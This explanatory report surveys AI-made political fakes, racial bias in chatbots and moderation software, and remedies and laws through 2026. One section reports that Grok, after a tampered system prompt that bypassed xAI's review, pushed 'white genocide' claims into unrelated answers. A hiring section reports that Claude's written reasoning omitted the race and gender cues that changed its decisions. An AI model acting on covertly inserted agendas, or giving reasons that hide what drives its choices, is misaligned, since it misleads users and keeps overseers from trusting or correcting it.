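The Dutch election of October 2025 shows why researchers should measure the number of fakes separately from their reach. AI content was fairly rare, but some deepfakes got 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). That figure describes some of the most successful fakes, not a typical one. The researchers still considered the election fundamentally fair.

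It is too early to judge the effect of AI fakes on the US midterms of 3 November 2026. Nir Grinberg and colleagues' study of who saw fake news on Twitter during the 2016 election came out in January 2019, more than two years after the vote. A list of deepfakes from the midterms would show what circulated, but to estimate how many votes they changed, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them. Forum AI's finding that chatbots often made mistakes about the election concerns people who asked a chatbot, not people who came across a fake.

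### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think so. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they respond to three common fears about generative AI:

- **More falsehoods:** The internet already had far more false content than anyone could read. Adding to the supply does little unless more people want it.
- **More convincing falsehoods:** Photo editing and professional-looking websites existed long before generative AI, and many people who spread falsehoods never bothered with them.
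- **Personalised falsehoods:** There was little evidence that tailored messages persuade people much better than general ones. Later experiments with chatbots have mostly supported this.

Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small group with strong motives to look for it sees a lot. In Grinberg's study, 1% of the Twitter users sampled accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sites. On average, a person in that 1% saw about 400 times as much as a person outside it.

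If AI falsehoods follow the same pattern, most of them will reach people who already see many falsehoods and may already believe them. Everyone else's attention is also limited, and someone who looks at 200 posts a day won't look at 400 just because the supply has doubled. Baird and colleagues add that people are generally hard to persuade of something that conflicts with their beliefs.

The exposure figures may not apply to AI-made images. Grinberg counted links to known fake news sites, which people often visit because they like the politics. That count would miss an AI-made video on an entertainment account. The posts in Drolsbach's study were about entertainment nearly twice as often as other misleading posts, so they may reach people who would never open a fake news site.

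Demand also isn't fixed. In the first hours of a war, millions of people want to see what is happening, and there may be very little real footage. AI can fill that gap immediately, showing any building in any city. People have always recycled old footage at such moments, but they had to find something that fitted.

Concentrated exposure can still do harm, because a few hundred people who believe a false story can start a riot even if the average voter never hears it. Budak and colleagues accept this and want platforms to be held accountable for what they show people at the extremes.

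Events since 2023 support the sceptics on elections. There is no good evidence that any of the cases above changed votes, and misinformation affected the 2024 elections less than many people had feared. The figures also fit the idea that attention limits misinformation. When the Iran war began, the share of fact-checks about Ukraine fell from 8% to 5%, then rose to 9% a month later as interest in Iran faded. This is only suggestive, because fact-checkers also follow the news.

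The sceptics' case is weaker on images. In three years, AI fakes have gone from a novelty to a regular part of false content, and on X they draw more views than other misleading posts. But if they mostly replace false captions, people may see no more falsehoods than before. We would need data on everything people see to measure this, and platforms rarely share it. I find the sceptics convincing about votes but not about crises, where a false picture can do harm within hours.

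### Confusion in emergencies

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a dip in American share prices, which recovered within minutes. The picture of the escaped wolf in Daejeon reportedly misdirected a search. Either fake could have an effect without changing anyone's deeper beliefs, as long as people acted on it before somebody corrected it.

Corrections on X are often too slow for that. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median AI-made video in their data got its first note after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. Other users could see the note only after it had received enough helpful ratings. Raters agreed more easily on notes about AI-made videos, though, rating 81% of them helpful, compared with 71% for miscaptioned videos.

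Software that looks for AI-made images can add to the confusion by flagging real ones. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems, which wrongly labelled between 15% and 31% of real images as AI-made. GPT-5-mini made the fewest of these mistakes and recognised 55% of the AI-made images. Suppose someone uses it to check 1,000 pictures from a war, of which 100 are AI-made:

| | AI-made | Real |
|---|---|---|
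| Pictures | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled AI-made | 55 | 136 |
| Labelled real | 45 | 764 |

Of the 191 pictures that the system labels AI-made, 71% are real. The test obscures this problem because it used equal numbers of real and AI-made images, and the label is more likely to be wrong when fakes are rarer.

### Doubt and trust

If voters know that AI can invent evidence, a guilty politician can call real evidence fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five experiments that measured it with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a made-up response from the politician involved.

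Politicians won more support by falsely calling a story about a scandal misinformation than by apologising or staying silent, but only when participants had read about the scandal. The false claim mostly failed when participants had seen a video. These denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI videos became common, so video may protect the truth less well now. The reaction to the Netanyahu videos suggests that some people already reject real footage, but it doesn't show how many, because those who post such claims may be a small and unusual group. Repeating the experiments with the same videos today would show whether the protection has weakened.

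In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. Only about 16% believed that Obama had said it. But 35% to 37% of those who saw a version without an explanation were unsure, compared with 28% of those whose version revealed that it was fake. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media.

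The evidence linking uncertainty to distrust is weaker than the rest, because the researchers didn't assign people to be unsure. Trusting social media less may be sensible. The harm comes when people also lose trust in reliable sources, or stop trying to find out what is true.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), by Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and two colleagues, describes a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers, chosen at random, saw how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones. Their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet they visited the newspaper's website and app 2.5% more often in the following days. After five months, 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

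The researchers attribute this to reliable sources becoming more valuable when fakes are common, even if people trust all news a little less. That is encouraging for established newspapers, but these readers already had a source they considered worth reading, so the experiment doesn't show how people without one would react. Baird and colleagues find that the clearest harms from false information are to individuals, such as deaths after false medical claims and money lost to fraud. They find much weaker evidence on how it affects democracy and marginalised communities.

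## Where do racial bias and misinformation meet?

Racial bias and misinformation meet when people use AI to fake evidence for a racial stereotype, when a chatbot repeats a falsehood about race, and when safeguards protect some groups better than others. Most of the evidence is individual cases, which can't show how common these harms are or whether they are growing. Only tests of chatbots and moderation software provide error rates.

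### Fake videos about food aid

In late 2025 a US government shutdown interrupted payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. AI-generated videos soon spread that appeared to show Black women abusing the programme.

Fox News treated some of these videos as real. On 31 October it ran a story headlined "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown", according to Black Enterprise's *Fake News! Fox News Falls For Racist AI Video Of Black Woman* (2025). The story drew on an AI-generated clip of a woman complaining about the cuts and talking about her "seven baby daddies". Blavity points out that people had been calling such clips fake for days. After online commenters objected, Fox changed the story and added a note that some of the videos "appear to have been generated by AI".

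KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that news reports linked the videos to the "welfare queen", a 1980s stereotype of Black women who live off public money and avoid work. According to figures in Black Enterprise, white people are the largest group of SNAP recipients, at 37%, and Black people make up about 26%. Viewers can learn that a video is fake without learning these figures, so they can still believe the stereotype. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) describes a user who knew that a video was fake but still urged others to share it because it fitted the user's views about SNAP fraud.

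Axios also found commenters who seemed to turn against SNAP after watching the videos. This is weak evidence that the videos persuaded anyone, because people who already disliked the programme were probably more likely to comment. There is no good estimate of how many people saw or believed the videos.

AI-made content about migrants in Europe is even less well documented. The fabricated World Cup scenes about Muslims and migrants are one example, but EDMO's figures don't show how many people saw them.

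### An altered photo from the White House

Governments can also publish altered images of real people. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Black civil rights lawyer, over a protest against immigration enforcement at a church in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photo of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. About 30 minutes later the White House posted an altered version that showed her sobbing and with darker skin, Blavity reports.

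The White House version was realistic and had no label or watermark. An official replied to critics that "the memes will continue", according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

The digital rights group EFF also pointed out that her skin had been darkened. The darkening may have been deliberate, but AI editing tools can change a picture's colours even when the user asks only for a different expression. Either way, the picture gives the false impression that she had broken down in tears.

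The correction was unusually easy because the original picture was already public, and news organisations could show the two versions side by side. The SNAP videos had no original to compare them with. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). People who saw only the White House post may still have missed the correction and her video.

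Google's system for detecting its own digital watermarks was less helpful than the original photo. The Intercept (2026) found that the system at first indicated that someone had used Google's AI tools on the picture, but that later tests gave different results.

### Grok and "white genocide"

Chatbots can spread racial falsehoods to people who never asked about race. For a few hours beginning on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, brought up the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a "white genocide". It did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

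Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, but xAI, the company that made Grok, confirmed part of it. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each question. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

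xAI said the person had got around its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had himself accused South African leaders of pushing for the genocide of white people, but that doesn't show who changed the prompt.

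The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust that month. In July it called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok seemed to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic content from its training data.

Most of the biases described so far came from training data or a badly chosen target, and developers did not intend them. In May, a single edit changed Grok's answers to many users. Better models wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow bad ones more reliably. The edit was easy to notice, though, and xAI could reverse it quickly. A subtler instruction might have lasted longer, but the eight-week experiment with hidden arguments about basic income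 suggests it might also have persuaded few people.

### Debunked medical claims about race

False beliefs about race are especially dangerous when they affect medical treatment. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial chatbots nine questions, drawn from discussions among four doctors and from earlier research on misconceptions among medical trainees. Bard, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function, according to a summary in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*.

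The kidney example shows how a false belief can lead to unequal care. Until 2021, the standard American formulas for estimating kidney function adjusted the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test results. A doctor who relied on a chatbot that still used the adjustment could refer a Black patient to a specialist too late.

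Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 did better on some of the same questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that the model rejected false premises about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but still gave some of the race-based answers that Omiye and colleagues had found. Health equity experts preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers, while doctors preferred those of the older Med-PaLM.

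All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence of how today's chatbots answer. The results also need a human comparison, since the trainees' misconceptions long predate chatbots. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, note that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain compared with white patients', probably in part because they underestimate it. A chatbot could reduce bias by correcting such beliefs, but if it repeated them, the doctor's mistake would seem to have independent support.

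### False answers in Russian and Chinese

A chatbot can also protect people less well because of the language they use. In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages and published the results in NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025):

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 39% |
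| French | 34% |

NewsGuard's figures show that chatbots spread misinformation more readily in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. They did as well in German as in English, and better in Italian and French, so the figures don't support NewsGuard's broader claim that chatbots do worse in languages other than English. NewsGuard says that chatbots do worse in some languages because they use whatever is most widely available in each, and that state media dominate in Russian and Chinese. This fits the *Nature* study of Chinese state media, which, according to NPR, found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

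NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) counts an answer as a failure if it contains a false claim or doesn't respond to the question, so these percentages are not rates of false claims alone. Part of the gap between languages could come from refusals, which are less harmful than falsehoods.

The July 2026 audit by Lin and Blachez is clearer because it reports false claims separately. The chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin, compared with 24% in English. For example, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president when asked in English, but said they had when asked in Mandarin, citing Chinese state media.

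The gap was reversed for ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot, which did worse in English. Meta AI had the biggest relative gap, with false answers 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin, but those rates represent only two and five answers out of 20. The two audits used different claims, prompts and definitions of failure, so the change from 51% to 33% in Chinese can't be read as an improvement.

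Language is an imperfect proxy for race, because speakers of Russian or Mandarin have many ethnic backgrounds and many Chinese Americans ask chatbots questions in English. The audits tested chatbots in different languages, so they show a higher risk of misinformation for anyone who asks about these claims in Mandarin. They don't show how often immigrants do so, or whether they believe the answers.

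Chatbots can also help people get past a language barrier. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. An AI tool found the source and summarised it in his own language.

### Hate speech that software misses

Moderation software, which platforms use to find harmful posts, also works better in some languages than in others. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested in 11 languages whether five open systems could tell harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. The systems did worse than a native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language.

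More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability, although Arabic speakers were no worse off. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, an online safety company, and the five systems differ in ways other than capability, so the finding needs to be replicated.

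Such failures can endanger an ethnic group. Sabadin and colleagues cite an Amnesty International report on the conflict in northern Ethiopia, which found that Meta's moderation systems mishandled posts targeting Tigrayans while its algorithms amplified them.

Even in English, software often misses racism in polite language. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services run by OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All of them missed too much implicit hate speech, which includes pseudo-scientific claims that darker-skinned people are worth less. They also flagged too many harmless posts about Black people and too many replies that argued against hate speech. A platform that relied on these services' scores could therefore leave up a racist falsehood and remove a reply correcting it.

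### Harmless posts in African American English

The opposite failure, software flagging harmless posts, is best documented for African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on tweets that paid raters had labelled. The first wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0% of non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones.

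The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets overall (94.3% against 87.5%). Both results can be true because the raters had labelled very few AAE tweets inoffensive. The classifier got 46.3% of those wrong but only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so they can have made up at most about 12% of the total. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAE speakers.

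Many of the raters' labels were doubtful. Of the raters who judged tweets in African American English (AAE) without being told the dialect, 42.5% said that a tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% of those who were told. Human moderators who don't recognise AAE may therefore make the same mistakes as the software.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used open model gave tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, against 0.15 for tweets in standard English. The two sets of tweets did not say the same things, so differences in content rather than dialect could explain some of the gap. The model is also old, but Törnberg's tests of dialect bias found the same tendency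 in most of the newer language models tested.

Newer systems also struggle with reclaimed slurs, insults that the targeted group now uses with pride or affection. Google is retiring Perspective API, a moderation tool that many platforms relied on, and platforms are turning to language models instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs for Black people, gay people or women. All eight did worst on the n-word, where almost none agreed with the majority verdict of Black raters more often than expected by chance.

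This is weaker evidence of racial bias than it seems, because the raters hardly agreed with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), the source of the ratings, reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.06 among the six people who rated the n-word posts, compared with 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. No software could reliably match a majority verdict that might change with one more rater. Some errors are still clear. WildGuard flagged every post that the raters considered harmless, though its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

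None of these tests measures how many harmless posts platforms remove. That number depends on the score at which a platform acts and on whether a person checks the flagged post. A platform may also show a flagged post to fewer people instead of removing it, without the author finding out.

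## Which remedies work, and do they keep pace?

Some remedies work well in tests, but the most effective ones are not the most widely used. Changing how a model represents race internally removed nearly all of the racial gap in simulated hiring decisions, while telling the model to ignore race often failed when the prompts were made realistic. On X, user-written notes cut the later spread of misleading posts by about half, but they usually take most of a day to appear. Legal remedies are slower still. The EU has postponed its main rules on biased AI to December 2027, and the US government has dropped several of its rules against unintended discrimination.

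### Hiding race, or telling a model to ignore it

The simplest remedy against bias in hiring is to remove names from résumés. It costs almost nothing, but other details can reveal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took résumés without names and added one line about a college alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white and of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). Models preferred the candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal other things besides race, so this test alone doesn't prove that race was the reason.

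Hiding names can also make bias harder to find. An employer that keeps no record of applicants' race can't compare how its software treats different groups.

Instructions to ignore race are easy to add to a prompt. Karvonen and Marks tried four of them, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With these instructions and simple prompts, all four open models they tested had racial gaps in interview rates of two percentage points or less. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 with the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

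All of these gaps favoured Black candidates. They stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, which suggests that this language wasn't the main cause. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that edits a prompt after testing it therefore can't assume that the result still holds.

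### Editing the model's representation of race

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. While a language model reads, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. The researchers altered those numbers as follows:

1. They ran the model on invented cases that differed only in the person's race, and averaged its activity for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a "race direction", the line along which the model's activity shifts when a person's race changes.
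3. They found the midpoint between the two groups on that line.
4. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint and left everything else alone.

In simplified form:

new activity = old activity − (position on the race line − midpoint) × race direction

Suppose résumés with Black names average 3 on this line and those with white names average −1, so the midpoint is 1. A résumé at 2.6 and another at −0.8 both move to 1, and the model can no longer use the line to tell them apart.

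| Test of open models | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt with instructions | 2 points or less |
| Realistic prompt with instructions | up to 11 points |
| Realistic prompt with instructions and the edit | under 2.5 points, usually under 1 |

The edit also removed most of the preference for historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had built the edit from cases that signalled race in other ways. This is fairly good evidence that the models were reacting to race in the college test.

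On a test of general knowledge, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. This is much less damage than Hu and colleagues caused when they reversed neurons at high strength, probably because moving activity to a neutral value disrupts a model less than pushing it in the opposite direction.

The method has been tested only on Black and white candidates, with no full job descriptions and no résumés or messages in African American English. The results may also conflict with the finding by Sun and colleagues that bias in word-association tests fell when models represented race more strongly. The tasks differ, so both results could be right, but a developer should check the edit on each task before relying on it. Employers that rent a commercial model can't make the edit, because only the developer has access to the model's internal activity.

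### Why outside audits can miss covert bias

Outside auditors usually see a system's decisions and sometimes its stated reasons, but those reasons are a poor guide to bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and they found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning.

Comparing outcomes is better, but an average can hide a problem. New York City requires employers to publish audits based on the impact ratio:

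impact ratio = share of a group selected / share of the most-selected group selected

An impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups, can hide bias against a dialect. Suppose a tool selects 40% of 1,000 white applicants. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 900 write in standard English, and the tool selects 42% of them, or 378. The other 100 use African American English in a recorded interview, and the tool selects 22 of them. It therefore selects 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group, and the impact ratio is 1.0, even though Black applicants who use the dialect are about half as likely to be selected as those who don't. To detect this bias, an auditor would have to submit the same answers in both dialects, as researchers do in a matched-guise test.

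Audits can also miss bias when they use simpler prompts than the employer does or test a software version the vendor has since replaced. Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce bias by fine-tuning on pairs of dialect texts, but this widened some gaps, so auditors need to retest the system after each attempted fix.

### Labels, records of origin and watermarks

AI companies can mark what their tools produce in two main ways. They can attach a record of origin to the file, usually in a format called Content Credentials, or they can hide a watermark in the picture or sound itself. Social media platforms can then read the mark and show users a label. A label appears only if every step works:

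chance of a label = chance the tool adds a mark × chance the mark survives the upload × chance the platform shows it

If each step works 80% of the time, only 51% of AI-made posts get a label.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, measured the result twice. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In March 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

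| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so high labelling rates are technically possible. Some failures began with the AI tool. Meta, for example, apparently did not add Content Credentials to images from its own AI site, although it helps run the group that promotes them.

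These rates are close to a best case, because Indicator used well-known tools from companies that have promised to help with labelling. A propagandist can use a tool that adds no mark. Users also have difficulty checking pictures themselves. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors from only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

Even if every AI image were labelled, most visual misinformation would not be, because only 16% of the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues counted on X were made with AI. If X labelled AI images at LinkedIn's rate, labels would appear on about 11% of the misleading images, compared with about 2% at Instagram's rate. A label also doesn't show whether an image is misleading, since many AI images are harmless.

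### User-written notes and their delay

Community Notes on X can address miscaptioned pictures and false text as well as AI fakes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that attaching a note reduced later reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. Notes about altered images or video were among the most effective. According to a review of earlier studies in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), people across the political spectrum also trust notes more than bare warnings such as "checked by fact-checkers".

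The weakness of these notes is that they are slow. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 10.4 hours before a post received its first note, and raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. About 88% of notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. Readers saw none of those notes, though some were presumably poor or unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on how fast a post spreads:

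share of reposts prevented = share still to come × effect of the note

Suppose half of a post's remaining reposts happen every six hours, and a note halves whatever is left:

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 79% | 40% |
| 7 hours | 45% | 22% |
| 18 hours | 13% | 6% |

Under these assumptions, a note that halves later reposts prevents only 6% of all reposts if it appears after today's typical delay. Very late notes may draw attention to posts that people had stopped sharing.

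Notes also provoke angrier replies, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). X's published formula ranks posts higher when they get more replies, which could offset some of a note's benefit. Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces a post's reach because it has a note.

Community fact-checking doesn't seem to stop the people it corrects from posting more falsehoods. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no significant overall change in how much misleading content they posted afterwards. The quarter of accounts with the worst records later posted 8.3% more of it, but they also posted more in general.

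### Could AI make corrections faster?

*Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to help write and evaluate notes. If AI wrote every note instantly and people still did the rating, the delay for health posts would fall from about 18 hours to about seven. In the example above, that would raise the share of reposts prevented from 6% to 22%. But the same raters would have more notes to judge, so a larger share of notes might never get a verdict. Letting AI do the rating would remove that bottleneck, but it would also remove the human agreement that makes people trust the notes.

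Some of the material for faster notes already exists in the comments under misleading posts. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of misleading posts with notes received a fact-checking comment within two hours. One such comment is weak evidence that a post is misleading, because posts with no proposed note typically had four by the time a note would usually appear. The number of comments is more useful, since posts that ended up with a visible note typically had about 15.

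Chatbots could also correct falsehoods by finding published fact-checks, and Stanford's test with BBC stories suggests that they answer well once they find the right page. But Full Fact's experience shows that publishing a fact-check isn't always enough, because the chatbot has to use it instead of the pages that spread the claim. Retrieval also can't help when little reliable information about the claim has been published.

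### European law

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Their providers must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

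The delay could last longer for existing software. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

The same regulation does make it easier to look for bias. Companies can now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in any AI system. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Companies must show that other data would not be enough, protect the records and delete them afterwards. They can still choose not to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

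The rules on marking AI content took effect sooner. Companies that make tools for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This has applied to new tools since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The law does not directly require platforms to turn the marks into labels, so it could lead Meta to add its missing marks without changing what Instagram shows its users. Indicator carried out both of its audits before the rules took effect.

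The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and fundamental rights, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. It doesn't make false statements illegal, and it leaves platforms considerable freedom to choose their remedies.

### The federal retreat in the United States

American law has long allowed some claims based on disparate impact, which don't require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, citing the original meaning of the law, constitutional concerns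 and compliance costs. The Department of Transportation has since done the same.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then did the same for lending. Its rule took effect on 21 July 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. Some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, keep their own strict rules.

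This retreat matters more for AI than for human decisions, because software rarely leaves evidence of intent. Nobody had to intend discrimination for the hospital algorithm to favour white patients, and Claude's written reasoning showed no sign of the preference that Karvonen and Marks measured. If victims have to prove intent, most racial bias in AI systems is nearly impossible to challenge. Hiring is a partial exception, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991. Agencies can't remove it by changing their rules, and private lawsuits such as the one against Workday can continue.

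### State and city laws

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024. It would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 and the state replaced it in May, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, starts on 1 January 2027 and mostly gives people information:

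- Companies must tell people when software will influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, a loan or a home.
- After a refusal, they have 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language.
- People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must look at the main evidence rather than simply accept the software's answer. This rule is sensible because people in experiments have followed biased advice. But a rejected applicant has to ask for the review, and few will know that the software treated someone else better.

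Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. For the first year, the law gives the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work will take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Most medical decisions by hospitals and health insurers are exempt, so the law would do little in a case like the hospital algorithm. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and a software developer can share liability. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

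Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

New York City has the longest record of enforcement. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish it. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law is very hard to enforce because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool, so a missing audit can mean either a violation or an exemption.

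In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years. When auditors called its helpline 12 times about the law, staff sent only three calls to the right place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives these figures and reports that the city agreed to most of the recommended changes.

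### Objections to regulation

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects mainly to the cost and timing of Colorado's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs and will issue the final rules only shortly before companies have to follow them. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the compliance deadline. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules at the same hearing. The Chamber is right about the timing, but the lack of a cost estimate doesn't show that the costs exceed the benefits, and nobody has measured the benefits either. The cost objection is most convincing in New York, where employers pay for audits that few applicants seem to have noticed.

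Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement changed little except the dates. If that is correct, companies will face the same difficulties in 2027.

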